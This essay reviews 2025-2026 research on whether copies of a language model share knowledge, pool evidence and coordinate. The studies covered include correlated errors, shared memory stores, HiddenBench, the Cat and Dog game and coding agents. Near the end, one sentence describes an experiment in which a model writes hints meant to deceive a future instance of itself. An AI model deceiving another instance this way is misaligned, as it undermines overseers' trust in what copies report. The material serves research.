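### Errors that copies make together

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how far the errors of a model's copies coincide. They gave 15 open-weight models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that can only be estimated, and collected about 2.5 million answers. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its copies share, and a remainder specific to that answer.

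The remainders were practically uncorrelated between copies. But the shared part made up 90.6% of the variance in errors across questions for the median model. The effective number of independent answers in a team of *N* copies is

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

where *ρ* is this share. With *ρ* = 0.906, thirty copies are worth about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of only 1.7%.

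The figure of 0.906 comes from small models making numerical estimates, so it does not carry over to logic puzzles. But Anne can use the same split to choose a column of the last table. If she knows how often copies solve this particular puzzle, Bill's and Cath's failures may be close to independent. If she only knows that copies solve 90% of all such puzzles, she has to allow that this may be one that nearly all of them fail, so the answer is nearer to the last column.

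Discussion among copies may not correct an error they share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies see each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, but the shared error did not improve.

The father could instead replace Cath with a different model. In the Fermi experiment, answers from different models were still correlated at 0.591, which makes thirty of them worth about 1.65 independent answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A different model would therefore be somewhat more independent of Anne, but she would know less about how it reasons.

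Shared errors do have one advantage for Anne. To interpret Bill's silence, she has to work out for herself what he would conclude from seeing a clean forehead. If she succeeds, the puzzle is probably not too hard for every copy, so Bill would probably have succeeded too. With a correlation *ρ* between their successes, Bill's chance of success rises from *q* to *q* + *ρ*(1 − *q*). For example, if *q* is 0.5 and *ρ* is 0.9, it rises to 0.95, and after his silence Anne is 95% confident that she is muddy instead of 67%. The correlation therefore makes copies good at predicting each other, although it also makes them poor at checking each other. If Anne makes a mistake about what Bill would conclude, Bill may well have made it too, and his answer may not reveal it to her.

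### A known probability instead of a known conclusion

In the coin example, "if B saw heads, B concludes H" was common knowledge. If B's reasoning can go wrong, this conditional is false in some possible states, so A no longer knows it. A and B can still have common knowledge of the weaker statement "if B saw heads, B concludes H with probability *q*".

The shared weights determine *q* for a given context, but A can't work it out from them. Asking a model to predict its own behaviour does not seem to help much either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' self-predictions matched their own behaviour hardly better than they matched other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). The average of other models' self-predictions was a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own self-predictions were (0.35 against 0.24).

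Running the model and counting the results is more reliable. An operator could give a hundred fresh copies the exact text that Bill would receive if Anne were clean, and announce the result to both children. They would then learn the value of *q* from evidence, just as they learned that they are copies. If the operator also switched off random sampling, one run would be enough in principle, because every copy would respond to that text identically. Anne would then know what Bill would conclude from seeing a clean forehead, and could again be certain of her own state.

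Otherwise she has to act on a probability. A probability is not enough in the original puzzle, where a child says "yes" only if it knows that it is muddy. But in Bayer and Chan's two-player game, claiming pays on average if the player is more than 80% sure. Anne reaches that level after one silence if *q* is above 0.75.

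## Copies of a language model that hold different halves of the evidence

In the muddy children puzzle, a child has to infer what another child saw from that child's silence. Copies of a model that can read each other's text don't need this inference, because one copy can tell the others its evidence. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the copies often fail to share their evidence, even when they could easily solve the problem if given all the facts.

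### Two factors and a shared store

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four instances of one model. Each instance received a short arithmetic task and a store where it could save intermediate results. The researchers presented the store as a convenience for the instance's own work and did not mention that other instances existed. At each of up to 20 steps, an instance could list the names of the saved entries, read an entry, write one or submit its answer.

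In the published example, two instances of GPT-6 Astra, A and B, each had to report the product of two factors, `C_A` and `C_B`. `C_A` is the sum of the digits of 659838, which is 39, and `C_B` is the sum of the digits of 861298, which is 34, so the product is 1326. A's task contained only the first number, and B's only the second. A could add digits as well as B could, so it could have computed B's factor if its task had included B's number. The other two instances had tasks they could solve alone, such as finding the eighth term of the sequence 3, 10, 17, 24.

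| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lists the entries and finds none | lists the entries and finds none |
| 1 | writes `C_A` = 39 | writes `C_B` = 34 |
| 2 | lists the entries and sees both names | lists the entries and sees both names |
| 3 | reads `C_B` and gets 34 | reads `C_A` and gets 39 |
| 4 | lists the entries again | lists the entries again |
| 5 | submits 1326 | submits 1326 |

At the start, the product was distributed knowledge between A and B. After step 3 both could calculate it, so it was mutual knowledge of level 1. It was not mutual knowledge of level 2, because the entries did not name their authors. A could see a value it had not written, but could not tell who had written it or whether that writer had read A's value.

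A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the environment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. The researchers then compared the shared store with a private one in both versions. With the private store, each instance received the same prompts and operations but could see only its own entries. They also tried leaving out the instruction to "check your workspace again before submitting". The table gives the number of runs out of 50 for GPT-6 Astra, with the original version first and the rebuilt version second.

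| Store | Told to check again | A or B wrote an entry | Some instance read another's entry | A and B both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | yes | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 49, 47 |
| Shared | no | 28, 23 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Private | yes | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Private | no | 27, 20 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The failures with a private store are unsurprising, since neither instance could calculate the other's factor. But they confirm that the pairs could not get the answer another way, such as by guessing.

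The results with a shared store depend on the task wording and settings as well as the model. In an earlier test by the second researcher, with different wording and a lower reasoning effort setting, GPT-6 Astra's pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs.

### Writing a result down and looking again

The instruction to check again mattered because every instance looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and its partner usually wrote an entry one step later. With the instruction, 99 of 100 instances in the original version and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one looked again after their partner had written, and all of them read the entry. Without the instruction, none looked again. Some had already submitted an answer, and others carried on without checking. Many would have found nothing, because GPT-6 Astra also wrote entries less often without the instruction.

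Other models failed at an earlier stage. The main study tested nine models, all with the instruction to check again. In the original version, Gemini 3.7 Flash never wrote down an intermediate result in 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 9 of 50. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in every valid run. General ability doesn't explain the difference, since some of the cheaper models wrote down results more often than more capable models in the same family.

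Reading was rarely the problem. Across both versions, there were 501 valid runs in which a listing showed an instance somebody else's entry, and in 493 of them an instance read such an entry. Abrahamsson and colleagues also tried putting both factors into the store before the start. Pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash then succeeded in all 100 runs, and pairs of Claude Sonnet 5 in 98 of 100. These models could use a partner's result but rarely left one for the partner to use. (The filled store also removed the need to wait and look again, so it doesn't prove that failing to write was their only difficulty.)

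The one visible effect of sharing a reasoning procedure was that copies tended to choose the same names for their entries. In the example, the other two instances were working on different sequences, and both saved their result as `eighth_term`. The second value, 77, replaced the first, 52. The instance that had written 52 read the entry, rejected 77 as wrong for its own sequence, and submitted 52. With the second researcher's wording, copies of GPT-5-nano often used names such as `calc` and `temp` and read back values that another copy had written over their own. The researchers counted 17 of 50 runs in which an instance read another instance's entry, but no pair succeeded.

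A shared habit of naming could help copies find each other's results, but A and B didn't need it. Both of their tasks contained the names `C_A` and `C_B`, so their common vocabulary came from shared evidence.

### Why this is not a test of common knowledge

The experiment shows that an instance can get the evidence it lacks from a store and use it, but it was not designed to show that the instance knows anything about its partner. GPT-6 Astra wrote its factor down about as often in a private store as in a shared one. The prompts were the same, so an instance couldn't tell at first which kind of store it had, and its writing is what we would expect from an agent keeping notes for itself.

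The recorded reasoning supports the same conclusion. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the logs of the original version for mentions of another worker, agent or process. Of the 381 instances that needed a partner's result and read another instance's entry, 21 had made such a mention, and none of those 21 ran on GPT-6 Astra. One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". Nearly all of these mentions came before the instance had seen any entry but its own, so they were guesses based on the task.

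The experiment also does not show whether being copies helped the instances, because the researchers did not try groups of different models. Reading "34" under the name `C_B` requires little knowledge of how the writer reasons. To test for common knowledge, the researchers would have had to tell the instances about each other and about who could read the store, and then give them a task where the right action depended on what their partner knew.

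### HiddenBench: agents who don't know what is missing

A and B could at least tell from their tasks which factor they lacked. Often an agent doesn't know that anything is missing, or that it holds a fact nobody else has. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) study this situation in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, using HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions that they first released in 2025. HiddenBench adapts the "hidden profile" experiments that psychologists have run on human groups since the 1980s. All agents receive the same facts, which favour a wrong option, and each also receives a private clue. Together, the clues reveal the right option.

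In one task, four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. West City lies across a bridge, East Town lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and walking trails. Everyone knows that a mudslide has blocked the trails, which makes North Hill look like a poor choice. The four private clues are:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
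- A massive fire has blocked the truck.

The first two clues together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel, so the villagers should drive to North Hill. No clue rules out much on its own. The leader who knows about the dam has little reason to mention it unless they know how high the river is.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models. When a single agent had all the facts in its context, it chose correctly 80.7% of the time on average. When the facts were split among several agents that discussed the problem, they chose correctly only 30.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion, at 67.1%, but scored about 98% when a single agent had all the facts. GPT-5-nano did no better after discussion than before it.

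People also find such tasks hard. On three of them, the accuracy of 24 groups of four people rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts.

### Failing to share or failing to combine

To find out where discussions went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the procedure on 18 of the tasks:

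| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent's first message includes all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them. In ordinary discussions, they kept returning to the facts they all knew and settled on an option before they had shared the clues. Like the two instances that agree on the probability that their coins match, they could agree without pooling their evidence. More discussion did not reliably help. On the three tasks that people also attempted, GPT-4.1 reached 23.3% after 15 rounds but 13.3% after 20.

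Part of the difficulty is that the researchers did not tell the agents whether their information differed. When they told GPT-4.1 agents that it did, accuracy on the same three tasks rose to 36.7%, and an instruction to share all information raised it to 46.7%. Forced disclosure achieved much higher accuracy, although on a larger set of tasks. Agents who know that their information differs still have to decide what to say. They may also have left out clues because the standard prompt asked them to keep each response to one or two sentences.

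Each model's results come from groups that ran on that model alone, so the agents appear to have been copies. But they had no reason to think so, because the prompt introduced the other agents' contributions as "messages from other people", and each agent in the village task read that it was taking part in a study with three other participants. HiddenBench therefore tests copies that know neither that they share a reasoning procedure nor that their evidence differs. Forced disclosure gave the agents only the missing evidence, which was nearly enough for them to solve the tasks.

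### What newer models do with split facts

Later work found a similar gap in newer models. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Consilience* that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43.1% on HiddenBench when they spoke in a fixed order, compared with 95.4% when every agent had all the facts.

Much of this gap closed when a controller decided who should speak next and what to ask. The simplest version followed fixed rules. It asked for a challenge if the group was confident but had heard little new evidence, and for an unshared fact if the discussion was repetitive. Otherwise, it usually turned to an agent who had said little. With these rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task. Across 15 models, average accuracy rose from 28.5% to 84.3%, above the 73.1% for agents who had all the facts but voted without discussion. By asking for unshared facts, the controller also indicated that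 such facts may exist, which gave agents some of the missing evidence about who sees what.

He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, compared what happens when agents exchange conclusions and when they exchange evidence. Four copies of Qwen3.8-27B worked on HiddenBench under different rules:

| What the copies exchanged | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% |
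| Answers and reasons, for two rounds | 68.8% |
| Answers and reasons, for three rounds, after a hint that the facts were split | 84.1% |
| A shared record with everyone's facts attached | 88.1% |
| Only their own private facts | 95.9% |

A single agent with all the facts and the same computing budget scored 94.2%, so passing on facts was about as good as having them from the start. Messages with conclusions worked less well because each copy drew its conclusion from incomplete facts, and the others often adopted it. Even when the shared record contained every fact, one copy's misleading argument could lead the others to the wrong answer. The improvement from 68.8% to 84.1% could be due to either the hint or the extra round, since the researchers changed both.

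In another experiment, each copy could read only one message but could give this right to another copy. In about a third of the runs, one copy collected enough rights to read every fact and became the group's hub. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%. Like the hat players without role labels, the copies had no assigned roles, and spent much of their effort negotiating or waiting for the hub. When the researchers chose the hub themselves, accuracy was 86.3% at about half the cost.

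He and colleagues built each group from copies of one model, as did Babu and colleagues except where they state otherwise. In one exception, groups of four different models also did well with the rule-based controller, reaching 87.9% with one assignment of clues and 96.6% with another. Models evidently do not need a shared reasoning procedure to pool facts of this kind, though these groups' scores depended on which model received which clue.

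### Evidence that an agent has to find

In HiddenBench, each agent receives its clue as a short, clear statement. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built similar problems from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a set of facts that were each necessary for the right decision and together sufficient for it. In a payroll tax problem, for example, one of these facts is that George received $5,012. They then compared three conditions for eight models.

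1. One agent receives all the necessary facts.
2. Each member of a team receives one of the facts, so one member is told about George's payment.
3. Each member receives a passage of source text and has to find the fact in it.

The success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points from the first condition to the second, and by another 19.9 points from the second to the third. An instance can therefore have the decisive evidence in its context and still not pass it on, because it hasn't recognised that the evidence matters. This second loss doesn't show up in the partition model, where the instance would already "know" the fact.

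Knowing which member held which facts also mattered here. In the finance problems, a coordinator chose which member should speak and asked a specific question. Compared with taking turns, this worked especially badly when one member held nearly all the facts, because the coordinator often asked for only some of them. Park and colleagues then added labels naming the topics of each member's facts, along with an instruction to report on every topic. The extra disadvantage shrank from 15.5 to 5.9 points, although the labels revealed none of the facts.

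More messages can also lower the success rate. In one set of tax problems, some members received source text that contained none of the necessary facts. The final decision-maker succeeded 21.2% of the time when it read everyone's messages, and 68.9% of the time when the researchers removed those members' messages and changed nothing else.

### Measuring what the agents know about each other

HiddenBench scores only the agents' votes. A group can get a perfect score even if no agent has any idea what the others have learned. In *Who Knows Who Knows?*, Song, Hu and colleagues propose a way to measure approximate common knowledge among language-model agents. The paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. A group would have approximate common knowledge of a fact if three things happened within a short time:

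- All agents agree about the fact and about what the others believe about it.
- They confirm this to each other in messages such as "I know that you know".
- None of them changes its beliefs about the fact for at least three turns.

The proposed test is a game in which agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and unlock a door together. They can all see a common transcript. One group would chat freely, another would be prompted to state its beliefs about the key, and a third would also have to state what the others believe and acknowledge what they know. Song and colleagues expect the third group to do best, but they report no data.

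The measure checks beliefs about beliefs only to the second level, which would not be enough for the puzzle with three muddy children. It also counts acknowledgements, which the third group is explicitly prompted to write, so that group could score higher just by following instructions. And it could miss a basis for common knowledge, in Lewis's sense, among agents who can all see that the transcript is public but never write "I know that you know".

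*Beneath the Surface* (2026) reports some data on a related question. Two copies of a model received the same stories, learned which other player knew them, and played a clue-giving game against two other models. Stronger models could use the stories to improve their play. In a further test, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories but only sometimes told them that the stories were shared. When the models weren't told, neither showed much sign of working it out during the game.

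## Copies told that their partner is a copy

The copies in HiddenBench failed mainly because each lacked the others' evidence. In the Cat and Dog game, which Hayler and colleagues gave to language models, each player knows what the other can see, but they can still fail because neither knows how the other will interpret a signal.

### The Cat and Dog game

Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob is behind a wall and sees only a light. Alice moves first and has four options:

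- End the game, which earns 1 point.
- Remove the wall, which costs 5 points and lets Bob see the animal.
- Turn the light on, which is free.
- Leave the light off, which is also free.

If Alice hasn't ended the game, Bob then guesses the animal or stops. A correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns 0.5. Alice and Bob share a score.

If Alice removes the wall, Bob can see the animal and guess correctly, so they earn −5 + 10 = 5 points. If she uses the light and Bob always guesses, the result depends on the probability *p* that he reads the light as she meant it. Their average score is then

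10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

which is more than 5 only if *p* is above 0.75. If Bob's reading is no better than a coin toss, the average is 0, and Alice would do better to end the game.

Two conventions would earn 10 points every time. "On" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the other way round, and the payoffs favour neither. Unless Alice can predict how Bob will read the light, she should remove the wall.

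Alice can also decide separately for each animal. Suppose she knows that Bob guesses "cat" 90% of the time when the light is on and "dog" 60% of the time when it is off. If the animal is a cat, she should turn the light on, which earns 8 points on average. If it is a dog, she should remove the wall, because leaving the light off would earn only 2 on average.

### The effect of the announcement

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so its copies succeeded with each other without being told that they were copies. The same convention failed with GPT-5.2, which read the light the opposite way. Pairs of different models generally scored well below the safe 5 points.

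Several other models had no consistent convention to share. Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same point in the game. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking guessed "cat" when the light was on, so two copies of it would be right only when the animal was a cat. In 100 games between copies, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points. GPT-5.2, which usually removed the wall, averaged 4.50.

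The researchers then added the announcement that the partner was an identical instance in a different role. A model with a stable idea of the natural convention could have worked out, as Alice, how it would read the light as Bob, and signalled accordingly. Instead, coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of cases, but now did so in about 5% and otherwise turned on the light regardless of what it saw. A pair playing this way averages about 0.25 points if Bob always guesses. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall over 95% of the time when they saw a dog, but this fell to around 50%. As Bob, they also guessed more often in situations where they had previously stopped.

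The announcement was true, but the instances wrongly behaved as if a common convention followed from it. An instance of GPT-5.2 turns the light on whether it sees a cat or a dog, as if "on" meant whichever animal it saw. Bob will therefore be wrong about one of the animals however he reads the light. In the earlier notation, all the instances share *f*, but *f* can favour a different convention in each context *c*. The prisoners Pia and Quentin would face the same risk if they were copies choosing between the odd and even rules.

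Alice would benefit from the announcement only if she could correctly predict Bob's reading more than 75% of the time without being influenced by the animal in front of her. She cannot learn how reliable her prediction is from being told that Bob is a copy. The announcement seems to have made the models more confident without making them more predictable.

Hayler and colleagues note that these failures could come from poor reasoning about the partner or from not recognising that no convention exists. The models were also reluctant to give up 5 points for certainty. In the failed episode with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any convention was arbitrary but still chose one and justified it as the usual one.

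### Newer models and a shared instruction

Newer models do not reliably play the game better. The table shows how often three of them, playing Alice without the announcement, removed the wall at different reasoning settings.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three more cautious, especially Claude Opus 5. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning lowered smaller models' scores because they more often imagined a convention and expected their partner to follow it too.

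Another test paired Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 in every combination. Pairs of copies averaged 4.5 points and pairs of different models averaged 2.9, but each combination played only five games, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 in all its games as Alice, so it must have removed the wall every time. It no longer followed its predecessor's convention, so a copy of the older model that relied on that convention would have mispredicted the newer one.

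A short instruction worked better than the announcement. It told the players to avoid any signalling convention they could replace with an equally good one. With this instruction in both prompts, every combination of the four models scored 5 points in every game. The instruction works because Alice no longer has to know how Bob would read the light.

The instruction can also prevent players from learning a convention. In a ten-round game with similar payoffs, players can learn from earlier rounds how their partner uses the signals. Copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 points out of 100 without the instruction. With it, they paid to reveal the answer in every round and scored 50.

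### Writing both roles in one context

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play the game. Each response contained a program for Alice and one for Bob, so the model chose both sides of the convention in a single context. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs of the same model and from different models.

| Model | Both programs from one run | From two runs of the model | With other models |
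|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

The figures for two runs come from only three pairs of runs per model. Two matching pairs and one opposite pair, for example, would produce a score of 3.33. Still, separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 mostly chose incompatible conventions, even though they had the same weights and prompt and the researchers had set the randomness of sampling to its minimum.

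GPT-5.2 almost always agreed with itself here, although its copies had no common convention when each played one role. A likely reason is that every run started from the same text. When two instances play the game directly, one context contains an animal and the other a light. (The two formats differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't prove that the context made the difference.)

The programs often based their conventions on an ordering of the words. Some programs put cat before dog and "on" before "off", so they used "on" for cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so they used "off" for cat.

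In a different game, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which with move A or C. Again there are two equally good conventions, as well as a safe move, B. But different models independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, and their programs averaged 9.53 points out of 10 with each other. They didn't need the same weights to coordinate, because the labels gave them all the same reason to choose one convention.

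### Coding agents that never meet

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had newer models write programs for longer games. In each run, a model had up to two hours to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. Every run began in a fresh session, with a differently worded prompt and no access to other runs. The model was told that its program would play with independently written partners and should not rely on a private convention, but the prompt did not mention copies.

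The researchers used three games. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes from changing recipes, which one of them may be unable to see. In Yokai, players look at hidden cards and move them to group them by colour. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give a limited number of hints.

The table compares two of the models with neural networks that learned by playing with copies of themselves. In each cell, the first number is the average score within a run and the second is the average between runs.

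| Game | Neural networks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, recipe button, simple | 154, −55 | 138, 137 | 134, 134 |
| Overcooked, recipe button, ring | 164, −12 | 152, 150 | 158, 130 |
| Overcooked, demonstration, simple | 172, 36 | 198, 191 | 200, 196 |
| Overcooked, demonstration, wide | 195, 40 | 213, 211 | 212, 203 |
| Overcooked, learned signals, simple | 145, −81 | 161, 155 | 174, 172 |
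| Overcooked, learned signals, wide | 194, −30 | 214, 177 | 231, 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards, perfect memory | 7.5, 1.6 | 7.5, 7.3 | 7.0, 7.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.5, 15.6 | 19.7, 19.4 | 20.6, 19.5 |

Across the six Overcooked kitchens, the networks averaged 171 points within a run but −17 between runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 179 within a run and 170 between runs. In Hanabi, the networks still scored higher within a run, and an improved training method reached 24.4 between runs, well above both models.

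Two networks from separate training runs have different weights, but GPT-6 Astra wrote all its programs with the same weights. Its runs could therefore agree because they shared habits. They could also agree because they followed the advice to avoid arbitrary conventions.

### Shared conventions or fewer arbitrary ones

When Chirra and colleagues changed the goal to maximising the score of a program playing with itself, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher within a run but lost more between runs. The weights were the same under either goal, so sharing them was not enough to produce compatible conventions, and the models also had to aim for compatibility.

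Programs written by different models also worked well together. In the Overcooked kitchens and Yokai games tested, mixed pairs beat the best between-run scores of the earlier methods. The strongest mixed pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. This suggests that compatibility does not depend on habits peculiar to one set of weights.

The programs show how they coordinate without a prior agreement. In the recipe-button kitchens, a cook can give up 5 points to display the recipe. This gives the partner the evidence directly, as removing Alice's wall does. In the demonstration kitchens, the cook who knows the recipe puts the first ingredient into a shared pot, and the other cook fetches more of that ingredient.

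The remaining two kitchens require signals with no fixed meaning, and there the programs learn from their partner. One program written by Claude Fable 5.1 considers 17 hypotheses about what the partner's signals mean and updates their probabilities after deliveries. One written by GPT-6 Astra records which ingredient the cook chose after each signal, reuses signals that worked and tries others when nothing happens. These programs gather evidence about the partner's procedure during the game, which Alice cannot do in a single round of Cat and Dog.

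Shared habits probably also help. The same GPT-6 Astra program starts with signals whose positions match the recipes and changes them only if they fail. Two runs that start with similar signals will have less to learn. Knowledge from training may matter too. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that follows human conventions, while the older methods averaged at most 5.6, although nobody had given the model those conventions.

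When the researchers supplied a written guide to the conventions, the score with the bot rose to 20.3. The score between separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 rose only from 19.5 to 20.8. The guide therefore helped much more with an outside partner than between runs, which were already nearly as compatible without it.

Memorised solutions can't explain all of the results. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked kitchens, and its programs also worked together in two new kitchens. In one of the new kitchens, programs from the same run scored 81 together and programs from different runs scored 77, while the networks' score fell from 80 to 36.

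Chirra and colleagues used newer models, longer games and repeated revision, any of which could have contributed to the improvement over the Cat and Dog results. Revision was not the only cause, because GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest earlier method between runs in nine of ten settings when it wrote a program in a single attempt. Most of the evidence suggests that the improvement came mainly from fewer arbitrary conventions and better adaptation, and less from shared habits. The researchers did not try to measure how much each contributed.

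### Answers that stand out

Players can also coordinate on an option that stands out to both of them, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. For example, two people who must name the same number from 1 to 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

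The questions came with three instructions: pick any answer, guess what somebody else would pick, or try to choose the same answer as a partner. The researchers measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to give the same answer. For example, if seven of ten players choose one answer and three choose another, this probability is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 53%.

The models agreed more than people did when they could pick any answer. This advantage shrank when they had to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions, so much of the models' agreement seems to come from similar preferences rather than reasoning about a partner. Groups of models from the same family agreed more than mixed groups, as one would expect if similar training produces similar preferences.

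More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. The logs of GPT-oss-120B often contained long arguments that ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first option in the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so two copies could both follow the rule of choosing the first one and still disagree, because they saw the list in different orders.

Aharon and colleagues also analyse when a unique focal point exists. If one player strongly favours one solution and the other favours a different one, there may be none. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 were in this position when they read the light in opposite ways. Players with identical preferences still need a way to break ties between equally prominent solutions. A small random adjustment to the preferences works if it is the same for both players. Random sampling in two copies doesn't work, because each copy samples separately.

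### When the announcement helped

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports a small benefit from telling models that their partner is a copy. Prompts described the partner as either an identical copy or "another person". Some models had to give the same answer as their partner, while others had to give a different one. Models told that their partner was a copy agreed slightly more when the goal was to agree and slightly less when the goal was to differ. Both effects were statistically significant.

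The models' explanations also changed when they were told that their partner was a copy. When trying to agree, they referred less often to what the partner would find most prominent and more often to a rule that would lead both players to the same answer. When trying to differ, they chose at random more often. Choosing at random makes sense for copies with no roles to tell them apart, since they would otherwise tend to give the same answer.

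These results are compatible with those from Cat and Dog. A model that has to match its own answer can consider its own question and expect a copy to face much the same one, whereas Alice has to predict an instance that has a different role and different information. Telling a model that its partner is a copy is therefore likely to help more when the copies' contexts are similar. The "another person" prompt had no significant effect on agreement when agreement was the goal, so merely mentioning a partner was not enough to produce the benefit.

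### What a clean test would vary

None of these experiments separates the effect of being a copy from the effect of knowing it. A clean test would vary the weights, the announcement and the contexts independently. In Cat and Dog, the most useful comparisons would be:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different weights | No announcement, same prompts | The effect of sharing a procedure |
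| Announcement or none | Same weights, same prompts | The effect of knowing about the shared procedure |
| Announcement or none | Different weights, same prompts | The effect of believing in a shared procedure that does not exist |
| Similar or different contexts | Same weights, with the announcement | Whether the procedure yields one convention across contexts |

If the announcement made players use the light more often, whether or not their partner had the same weights, but did not raise the scores of copies or other pairs, it would only be making players more confident. If it raised the scores of copies and lowered those of other pairs, copies would be making real use of what they share.

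Alice and Bob can't have identical contexts while they play, but an experimenter could make their contexts more similar. Both instances could read the same text and write down a convention for both roles before learning which role they have. The experimenter could also make the contexts less similar by giving Bob the rules in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in the alphabet. Hayler and colleagues found that translating the rules for the whole game changed how some models played, although the payoffs were the same.

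The test should also vary who knows about the announcement. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which a tailor and a surgeon must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". In one version, each knows the other's profession and both know this. "Stitches" is a natural choice because it fits both professions. In another version, only the tailor knows the other's profession, and the surgeon knows that the tailor knows. The surgeon might then choose "scalpel" and expect the tailor to predict it. An experimenter could similarly tell both players that they are copies, with each hearing the other being told, or tell only Alice.

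Another design separates the copies' contexts completely. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), a model writes descriptions of two words for a future instance of itself, which must identify the target word with no memory of writing them. In one condition, the writer tries to make this instance choose the wrong word. A clear hint or a good deception might work on any model, so success alone wouldn't show that the writer had used its knowledge of the reader. To test that, the experimenter would have to give the same descriptions to other models and check whether they worked better on copies.

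In each condition, the experimenter should record what Alice does for each animal and how Bob reads each state of the light, because scores alone may not show why the players succeeded or failed. Two players who always remove the wall earn 5 points without sharing a convention. An average of 0 could mean that Alice always turns the light on, or that the players' conventions match in half the games and clash in the other half.
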